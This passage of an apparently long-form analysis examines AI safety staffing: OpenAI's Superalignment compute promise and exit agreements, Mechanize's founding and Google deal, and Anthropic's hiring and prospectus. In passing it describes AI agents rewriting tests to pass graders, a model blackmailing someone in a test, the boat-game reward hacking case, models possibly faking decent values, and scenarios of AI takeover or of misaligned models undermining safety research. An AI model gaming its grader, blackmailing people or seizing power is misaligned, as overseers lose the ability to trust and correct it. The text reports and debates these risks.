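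OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that it's hard to say what would have broken it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first, with most of the computing in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. On the last reading, which is the most generous to OpenAI, the company was keeping its promise until it disbanded the team after ten months. A researcher who had changed fields because of the 20% would still have had good reason to feel cheated.

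It's unclear how much the board crisis contributed to the team's shortage of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said chips became harder to get afterwards. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, never returned to work. But another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for "quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported. He complained that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving under oath. He said he had "a big new vision" that he thought suited a new company, and he announced one, Safe Superintelligence, that year.

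OpenAI then disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI would rely more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about future ones. This approach is defensible because researchers learn a lot from real systems. But *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) points out that some of the best methods for controlling today's chatbots came from people worrying about AGI. A company that drops long-term research may therefore miss out on similar methods later.

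### The exit agreements

Few former employees had criticised OpenAI in public, and in the same month as the resignations, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed one reason. Her report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described an exit agreement that forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

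Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, gave up his equity rather than sign. Jacob Hilton had signed about a year earlier and said he did so only to avoid losing his. Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would never cancel their vested equity. Quartz reported that the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from existing non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed a majority of past employees but not all of them. A later forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, noted that few had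 publicly confirmed their release.

A threat like this works even if no one carries it out, as long as employees believe it. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence about why they left. Some may have been happy with OpenAI, and others may have had a lot of money at stake. The agreements also harmed people deciding whether to work there, since former employees are normally the best people to ask.

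### Where the safety staff went

Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He said nobody had organised the departures, which were just "people sort of individually giving up". These are one critic's estimates, but Goldman could name ten people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

Goldman doesn't say where the ten went, and the known destinations of OpenAI's former safety staff vary. Leike joined Anthropic eleven days after he resigned, and Sutskever started his own company to build advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Jade Leung went to work outside AI companies, Kokotajlo in forecasting and Leung at the UK's AI Security Institute. These four prominent people are a poor sample of the safety staff who left. Some members of the Superalignment team stayed at OpenAI and did similar work on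 other teams.

A safety researcher who moves to a rival stays in the field, but the move may still make the field's work less valuable overall. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the value of a company's safety team grows with the square root of its size, so the first few people matter most. If 14 people leave a team of 30 and join a rival's team of 40, the combined value of the two teams falls by about 4%. A researcher who lacked chips at the old company and gets enough at the new one could easily make up for that. But the team they left loses 27% of its value, and this matters more than the combined loss if that company goes on to build the more dangerous model.

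In late 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and was particularly worried that a few companies would control too much of it. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that they could apply for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. About half the team left the company. She also told the jury that Musk's company, xAI, probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did.

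OpenAI added some oversight in this period, setting up a safety and security committee in May 2024 and appointing Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board that August. A committee can recommend delaying a model, but it doesn't replace researchers with the expertise to study the model.

Evidence on OpenAI's safety staff since then is patchy. Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of the field included 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, close to Kokotajlo's figure of 16 a year earlier. The two probably counted different kinds of staff, so the similar figures only weakly suggest that the decline had stopped. Parmy Olson's 2026 headcount of four companies is too loosely defined to show whether OpenAI replaced the kind of researcher it lost. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) reported that two watchdog groups had collected legal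 documents, press reports and insiders' accounts of the company's safety culture in "The OpenAI Files".

### What each camp concluded about hiring

Accelerationists took the crisis as a warning about whom to trust with power. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may decide that the company is expendable, and Toner's remark about OpenAI's mission suggests that this can happen. Investors would understandably want to keep such a person off the board. But OpenAI had told its directors to put the mission first, so the remark is also evidence that Toner was following that instruction.

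Refusing to hire people worried about AI risk would be a much bigger step, and OpenAI could hardly have been built that way. Sutskever, who initiated Altman's dismissal, was its chief scientist. A strict rule would also have excluded Altman, who had publicly warned about the risk of extinction.

Goldman reported a milder objection from AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought the danger was overhyped and AGI was decades away. If they were right, OpenAI lost little when its AGI safety staff left. Their forecast was respectable in August 2024, but it looks much weaker after two more years of progress.

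Safety advocates drew several lessons, some of which conflict. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and concluded that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. On their view, a safety-minded employee shouldn't count on the board for protection. 80,000 Hours cut back its OpenAI listings but didn't drop them.

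Kokotajlo didn't regret joining OpenAI. He had learned useful things there and thought he had probably made a positive difference, but he wished he had left sooner. He warned those who stayed about groupthink, since people at an AI company have a strong incentive to conclude that the world will be better off if their company wins the race.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The Independent that competition between companies will shape AI, and that people's intentions and ideologies "don't really matter that much". If he is right, both camps are wasting their time arguing over who takes which job. The November crisis is some evidence against him, because 747 employees settled it and a different staff might have let Altman go. But many of the 747 stood to make millions of dollars if Altman returned, which is the sort of pressure Hendrycks had in mind.

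## Mechanize: researchers who left Epoch AI to speed up automation

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started Mechanize, a company that aims to make AI capable of automating every job in the economy. They had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures how quickly AI is improving and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder of the AI safety movement. Besiroglu told The New York Times that they wanted to automate all jobs "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*. Some safety advocates called them traitors.

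Landau-Taylor had complained three months earlier that the safety movement kept supplying people and money to the industry it feared, and Mechanize looked like a new example.

### What Mechanize builds

A language model can be trained on millions of finished computer programs, but very little text records how engineers wrote them, including the approaches that failed. When the founders announced the company, they said that AI models were unreliable, lost track of long tasks and couldn't carry out long-term plans. They proposed to correct these weaknesses by having models practice in simulated workplaces.

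Mechanize's staff set up a realistic software project and give an AI agent a task, such as adding a feature or finding a bug in unfamiliar code. When the agent finishes, a grading program scores its work. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Without that last step, the same setup can be used to test a model. One of the company's tests, released in May 2026, gives an agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Mechanize's customers are the developers of the strongest models, not the public, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

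A model learns whatever the grader rewards. If the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, an agent can score well by rewriting the tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed this kind of cheating as a safety problem in 2016, and Mechanize has a commercial reason to prevent it. So although the company is devoted to automation, it does some work that a safety researcher would approve of.

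Grading is harder outside software, because a computer can check whether a program runs but can't easily check whether a manager settled a quarrel well. Mechanize wants to teach agents to handle tasks "that lack clear criteria for success" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*). The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed the founders, doubted that reinforcement learning would work for such jobs. In 2026 the company was still focused on software engineering.

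### The talks with Google and the hires

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. According to 智东西, its investors include Adam D'Angelo, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. D'Angelo was one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Accelerationists saw the dismissal as an attack by doomers, but D'Angelo was willing to invest in a company that aims to automate all human work.

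On 5 August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Its four sources said the proposal was for Google to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, which Mechanize would still own and let others use. Mechanize had about 35 employees, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), so the deal would be worth more than $40 million per employee, though part of the money would pay for the licence. Google had made a similar deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025 for about $2.4 billion. eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI* noted that Google and Mechanize had not announced an agreement and that the details could still change.

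Google had made the hires by 12 September. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly went with him, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relayed a second Business Insider report. The IT之家 article mentions the loss of the founding team but doesn't say where Barnett and Erdil went. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to stay in business. IT之家 describes the financial terms as public, but it gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, which may not be what Google paid.

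When Mechanize launched, several people on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the outrage was disproportionate, because start-ups often announce enormous ambitions and mostly fail. Google's interest makes their view harder to believe. But Google wanted help with coding, where its models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the new staff only help Google catch up, they will have intensified the race between the companies without necessarily advancing what the best models can do.

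### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Fortune also quoted a critic who saw the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research "was directly feeding into frontier capability work".

These critics had reasons to feel cheated. Epoch had asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024. Its staff had built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and writing tests that a computer can grade is good preparation for founding Mechanize. Epoch also reposted the company's announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. Oliver Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's tests. Someone else later claimed that Coefficient Giving had "basically" funded Mechanize,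 but conceded when challenged that it was too strong to say the founders had definitely built the company while working at Epoch.

However, nobody in the dispute has pointed to a promise that the founders broke. Mowshowitz (2025) called Epoch an "AI Safety organization" in *You Better Mechanize*, but other people on the forum had understood it as an impartial group that studies where AI is going. Its figures were useful to anyone interested in the subject, and the forecast *AI 2027*, which warns of catastrophe, relies heavily on them.

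The founders hadn't hidden their opinions either. Barnett had been posting his objections to the usual arguments about AI risk on the movement's forums. He and Erdil had recorded a long debate for Epoch, and one listener recalled that they were practically laughing at those arguments by the end. Mowshowitz, who thinks their beliefs are badly wrong, wrote that anyone who held them would want to start this company.

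The funders had paid for research on AI trends and got it, so the charge is weak as an accusation of bad faith. It is stronger as a complaint about results, because money meant to reduce the danger from AI supported three people while they gained skills and reputations that they then used to speed up AI development. One forum commenter argued that critics were confusing the two and were really bothered by which side the founders had joined. That seems right, since few of those critics would have called it treachery if three Epoch researchers had left to campaign for a pause.

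Forum members suggested two remedies. One was that an organisation whose views change should offer to return its unspent grants or pass them to a recipient the donors prefer. The commenter who proposed this compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that turns moderate and keeps spending progressives' money, but acknowledged that Epoch's change, if there was one, was smaller. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours would then owe refunds to donors who gave before it made AI its main focus.

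A refund would also have recovered little. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. If it had spent that money evenly, about a sixth would have been left when Mechanize launched, and refunding it would have taken money from the researchers who stayed at Epoch.

The other remedy was to hire people who share the movement's values. This might suit a campaign group, but it would damage a forecasting group, since no sceptic would trust estimates from a group that hired only people who believed in the danger. Another commenter drew the more modest lesson that funders should find out what an organisation's staff believe instead of inferring it from the subject they study. Shorter grants would let funders react faster when opinions change, though researchers who need to please a funder every few months may be less willing to report unwelcome findings.

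### What Epoch's director said

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, did not join Mechanize, but he defended its aim. He wrote that on balance he supports faster AI development "so we can benefit earlier from it". He isn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, and worries more about a few people gaining too much power or humanity slowly losing control. He said he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He stressed that his staff disagree with one another and that he was speaking for himself.

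His most controversial remark was that he "selfishly" cared about his friends and family benefiting from AI. He wrote that it might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives whether explosive growth arrives in ten years or twenty. Several effective altruists, who are supposed to count everyone's interests equally, found the remark disappointing. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the movement, replied that few effective altruists claim to care as much about strangers as about the people they love.

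A more careful objection was that someone whose job affects everybody should be impartial at work, as a politician should be when voting on a law. Sevilla's defenders answered that Epoch can't bring a cure to his relatives without bringing it to everyone else's. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because old people gain more from faster progress than children do, and someone thinking mainly of elderly relatives may accept a risk that would be unreasonable for a five-year-old.

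In reply to a hypothetical question on social media, Sevilla also said he would refuse a 100-year delay that cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. But he would seriously consider it if the risk fell by a factor of 100. That would leave a risk of 0.15%, less than one percentage point lower than in the offer he refused, so it is odd that it should make such a difference. He added that he didn't think humanity faced any such choice.

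### Why Barnett is optimistic

Barnett still considers himself an effective altruist, and complains that a prominent member of the movement publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" over what he sees as an ordinary disagreement. He has put the chance of doom this century at under 20%, and says several people at Yudkowsky's institute put it at 80% or more. A 15% risk, for example, would be terrifying in any other industry. His case for speed depends less on the size of the risk than on his belief that a pause would do little to reduce it.

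He doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade, because they would usually gain more from trade than from war. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might be far smarter than everyone else but would still have little reason to attack the state.

Barnett also thinks alignment is going well. He argues that GPT-4 may have only pretended to have decent values, but that the simpler explanation is that it learned them. He also argues that because checking work is usually easier than doing it, people should be able to supervise a model slightly smarter than themselves, then use that model to supervise a smarter one, and so on. A reader objected that OpenAI's Superalignment team had tried something like this with a chain of increasingly large models.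 The chain helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers, which is much closer to the supervision Barnett has in mind.

His other reasons are about politics and ethics. He thinks societies regulate new technologies too much, so campaigning for AI rules will probably make things worse. He expects advanced AIs to be conscious and sees no impartial reason to rank human values above theirs. He also gives a lot of weight to people alive now, who would gain most from cures for ageing. But he wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction to get those cures.

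Mechanize's own success would weaken the argument about trade. People and AIs have reason to trade as long as each has something to offer, but if Mechanize succeeds, human labour will be worth almost nothing, and people will have only their land and savings to sell. As one commenter pointed out, an AI might then gain more by taking the land than by buying it.

Barnett has estimated a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that this will happen within 100. Luke Drago, co-founder of a start-up that builds AI to help workers instead of replacing them, quotes the estimate in *Technocalvinism* and asks why someone who believes it would speed up automation. Barnett answers that wages aren't the only income. He says people could live on welfare, dividends, family support, charity or jobs such as childcare, where customers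 prefer a human, and that an automated economy would be rich enough to keep everyone comfortable.

Mechanize has argued that governments will share this wealth, because they already tax the rich to pay for large welfare programmes that the rich would abolish if they could. Drago replies that most states that rely on oil revenue have looked after their citizens badly, because their governments don't need them to work. Mechanize's evidence comes from countries that still depend on their workers and taxpayers, and that dependence would end if Mechanize succeeded. Barnett has acknowledged that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that AGI might then be bad for them.

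### The founders against Yudkowsky and Soares

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the founders' case against the fear of extinction, in reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and never say what evidence would prove them wrong. Andreessen had made the same complaint in 2023.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, and nobody could have predicted that they would love ice cream. The founders think this comparison fails because evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. The founders think it is more like raising a child, which has fairly predictable results. For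 example, a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to charge interest on loans will probably think so too.

This is the best argument in the essay, and it does make the results of training look less random. But engineers still have to reward the right behavior. The founders name flattery and cheating on tasks among the most plausible risks from AI, and both can arise when a model learns exactly what it was rewarded for but its makers wanted something else.

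They also go through the book's examples of AI misbehaviour, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and object that all of it is recognisably human. This is less comforting than they suggest because, as one reader replied, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous, so an AI doesn't need alien motives to be a threat.

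Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Mechanize's founders answer that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but no sensible person assumes so without evidence. However, nobody trained the colleague over millions of attempts to look generous. On the forum where a member reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay, a commenter objected to a demand that only experimental evidence should count. Engineers rely on theory for failures they can't risk observing, though they should be less persuaded by a theory that hasn't predicted anything yet.

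Like other accelerationists, the founders expect engineers to make AI safe by fixing what goes wrong, as they did with cars. Yudkowsky and Soares say that once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, the first serious mistake would leave no one to correct it. The founders reply that there is a wide range between harmless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is too strong for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. They say AI models will pass through the same range, and people will have time to notice and correct problems.

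The time available to find and repair each fault in a model depends on how quickly models improve. A company that speeds up AI shortens that time, so the founders' best reason for thinking AI will be safe is also a reason to be wary of their business.

### Is the course of AI already fixed?

In *The future of AI is already written*, published about seven weeks before their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that nobody can stop full automation. In their view, inventions depend on earlier inventions, and once the parts are available, someone soon combines them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate that enough computing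 power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley and reject the idea that it is a ship with a captain.

The Mechanize researchers admit that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They argue that nuclear weapons have no substitute, and that many countries built them. They put AI that replaces workers in the same class as nuclear weapons. In their example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that a country that used AI only to assist workers would fall behind.

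Drago calls this "technocalvinism", after the Protestant doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved, and points to exceptions in the history the founders cite. They list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented independently, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never built carts, even though they had people to push them. Renewable energy became cheap because governments and investors supported it for years while it was losing money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations.

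These examples refute the claim that technologies must arrive in a fixed order. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about technologies with overwhelming advantages, because several show people making an invention arrive sooner, and none shows a great power going without an invention that its rivals had. Drago replies that the narrower claim can't be disproved, because if humanity never develops a technology, the founders can always say its advantage wasn't decisive. The founders themselves criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for making claims that can't be disproved.

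Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the essay leaves out the possibility of humanity getting better at acting together. He called it the kind of thinking that results "when smart people do evil things" and need to justify themselves. Someone who had followed the founders for longer replied that they had held similar opinions well before they had a company to defend. Kulveit then found a comment from about two years earlier in which Barnett described humans gradually handing all power to AI, called the result "very bad", and suggested that people might use AI to foresee and prevent it. Barnett answered that he had chosen his words poorly, and that he objects to AIs seizing power by force but not to their acquiring it through law and trade. That explains why he no longer calls the outcome bad, but not whether he still thinks people could avoid it.

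The founders say that barriers can "only delay the inevitable", but a delay would be enough for most safety advocates, and those who support a pause hope researchers will use the time. The founders also dismiss human cloning as a counterexample because the world has gone without it for only about one generation. That argument helps the safety advocates, because a generation without superintelligence would be a longer pause than most campaigners ask for.

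Their other argument, that full automation is desirable, gets much less space. *Water Above the Ocean*, which also takes the view that technology largely determines how societies turn out, counts "a paragraph and a half" of argument for this claim and no evidence.

If full automation is inevitable, the founders' own work might seem pointless, and Drago says that people who really believe something is inevitable needn't do anything to bring it about. That goes slightly too far, because they may still want it to happen sooner. Suppose that automation would end all deaths and that Mechanize brings it forward by one day. The founders could then take credit for saving about 170,000 lives. But if an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, losing a day of it would cause about 220,000 deaths on average. These assumptions are invented, but anyone who thinks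 it is worth working to speed up automation has to accept that it might also be worth working to delay it.

The founders' historical examples also pose a problem for them. Gray's lawyer filed his design for a telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day Bell's was filed, and would have done so even without Bell. The more convincing such examples are, the less reason there is to think any one inventor matters, and the same must apply to three researchers building simulated offices to train AI agents. To believe that their company makes a real difference, they have to think that others would have been noticeably slower to do the same work.

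They evidently thought individual engineers mattered, since the essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago considers the claim of inevitability a recruiting tactic, useful because few people can advance the strongest models and some of them have moral doubts about doing so. Google apparently also thought particular people mattered, since it discussed a deal worth more than $1.5 billion rather than wait to find the same skills elsewhere.

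## Anthropic as an employer, criticised from both sides

In the months before Google hired Mechanize's engineers, Anthropic hired researchers from Google. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had joined in May. The arrivals became a running joke, and according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), X users posted mock announcements that Albert Einstein and the footballer Erling Haaland had joined too.

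Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic, but it also hires people to make AI more capable. Accelerationists accuse the company of frightening the public to get laws that suit it. Some safety advocates say it has turned their movement into a recruiting channel.

### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. They reason that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for developers who worry about safety to be among the leaders. The company calls this a "calculated bet" in its document on how Claude should behave. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write that document.

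Carlsmith joined Anthropic for the research and the influence over rivals. Both depend on having strong models, so the bet works only if Anthropic keeps up with those rivals, which takes engineers, chips and a great deal of revenue. By this reasoning, someone who sells Claude to banks also serves the mission. 80,000 Hours doesn't go that far, and advises most readers against sales jobs at AI companies.

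Anthropic raises its mission from the start of hiring. On its application forms, it has asked candidates why they want to work there and told them that it values the answer highly. But a candidate can write a moving answer about the future of humanity without being sincere, especially with Claude's help. A better test of sincerity is whether a candidate will accept less money than a rival offers.

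Anthropic's staff seemed to value the mission over money in the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering some AI researchers enormous pay packages. Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast that many of his employees had turned Meta down, and that Meta was trying to buy a commitment to the mission that money can't buy. He refused to match the offers because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally good colleague. A year later, according to a second-hand account in 新智元, he warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission.

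### What the prospectus told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance these interests is weaker than the duty OpenAI's directors had in 2023, which was to put humanity ahead of profit.

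The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Other employees get a separate class of share, which pays nothing and carries a vote on a few questions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together use their votes to overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees overruled their board by threatening to quit. Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to do something similar, so the people it hires now will help decide how much protection the trust gives. If Amodei is right that newcomers care less about the mission, that protection is getting weaker.

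Anthropic is also frank about danger in the document, at least by the standards of such filings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which the company admits are a worry "within our organization". Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work.

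Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Few companies tell investors that their product might end humanity, but the warning is mild compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI does so.

A safety-minded applicant can learn more from Anthropic's business plan than from its list of risks. Mowshowitz takes the plan to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, that its central aim is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This matters to anyone who joins hoping that the company will one day stop on its own.

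### Who joins and who leaves

The newest hiring figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 research scientists, engineers and similar technical staff at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported the results in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | People hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there |
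|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |

The last column covers the 12 months before August 2026, and the growth rates are averages since 2022. DeepMind's own ratio was about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023. DeepMind is still gaining people overall, but its share of these hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% to 18.6% over the three years to 2025–26.

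The 22-to-1 ratio of hires to departures mostly reflects growth rather than loyalty. Suppose two companies with 1,000 employees each lose 100 of them in a year. If the first hires 2,200 people and the second hires 200, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though their employees were equally likely to leave.

The growth rates make it possible to correct for this. If a company's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and it hires *R* people for each one who leaves, the share of its original staff that leaves is

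*g* / (*R* − 1)

This gives 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. Dividing by the average number of staff during the year, which is fairer to companies growing this fast, gives about 4% and 14%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods, but the gap is large. Anthropic having newer staff can't explain it, since by the same figures about three in five people at each company had joined within the year.

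In 2025 the venture firm SignalFire measured retention directly and found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic was clearly keeping people better than OpenAI, but hardly better than DeepMind, which didn't recruit mainly on fear of catastrophe.

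Neither set of figures separates safety researchers from people who make models stronger, and public profiles don't record why anyone moved.

### Mission or money?

People also had many reasons to choose Anthropic that had little to do with extinction. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of generous offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research and moved people from open-ended science to its Gemini models.

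Anthropic's finances alone make it an attractive employer. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its revenue at $6.6 million per employee, not far below the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million. Its November share sale, at $83 a share, raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

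A rising share price also makes it expensive to leave. Suppose an engineer joins with $400,000 of shares, a quarter of which vest each year, and the price rises tenfold. (Anthropic's valuation rose by roughly that much between September 2025 and its first day of trading, although part of the rise came from new investment.) An engineer who leaves after one year gives up $3 million in unvested shares. A rival would have to replace that sum to hire somebody who originally cost $400,000, and Anthropic's staff would look unusually devoted.

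The same rise makes the refusals of 2025 harder to interpret. An employee could have turned Meta down out of conviction or because they expected Anthropic's shares to soar, and would have made a lot of money either way.

Many researchers also want to work on the best models. David Krueger told Transformer that they often feel they have to be in industry to do so, although some company employees say they get little more access than academics do. The wish to work on those models would draw a researcher to Anthropic whether or not its mission appealed to them.

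One recruiter's ranking suggests that a company can keep its staff without a safety mission. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports that J.C. Christian, who runs a headhunting firm, named Anthropic as the American technology company whose staff are hardest to poach, followed by OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Palantir, a data company that sells software to armies. This is one headhunter's opinion, given at a meeting for investors. But if xAI and Palantir can keep their staff, almost any strong sense of purpose may be enough, and so may a rising share price.

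OpenAI is the most useful comparison, because it also grew fast, built some of the strongest models and had shares that employees expected to become valuable. Anthropic still lost people at less than a third of OpenAI's rate. Some of the difference may be due to Anthropic's mission, and some to OpenAI's board crisis, its treatment of safety staff and the faster growth of Anthropic's business.

The mission probably explains the early recruits best. Somebody who left OpenAI in 2021 for a company with no product was taking a risk, and could have made good money by staying. The mission explains much less about a software engineer who joined in 2026, shortly before the largest share sale in history.

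Better evidence may come soon. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. If money was keeping them at the company, more of them should leave as they become free to sell the rest. Where they go will also matter, because someone who sells their shares and joins a safety charity would be leaving because of the mission.

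### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it as an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argued, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

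Clark's main example was a boat in a video game. In 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI, engineers there trained a program to play a racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in the middle of the course, repeatedly hitting the same target and catching fire, because this scored more points. Clark thinks rewarding a chatbot for seeming helpful creates the same problem. He also pointed to Anthropic's newest model at the time, which showed more signs of knowing what it was, and to AI tools that had begun writing parts of their successors.

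The essay's policy proposals are milder than its imagery. Clark wanted companies to listen to the public, and told people to demand that companies publish data on jobs, monitor harm to children and disclose alignment problems. He called himself an optimist about both the technology and the chances of aligning it.

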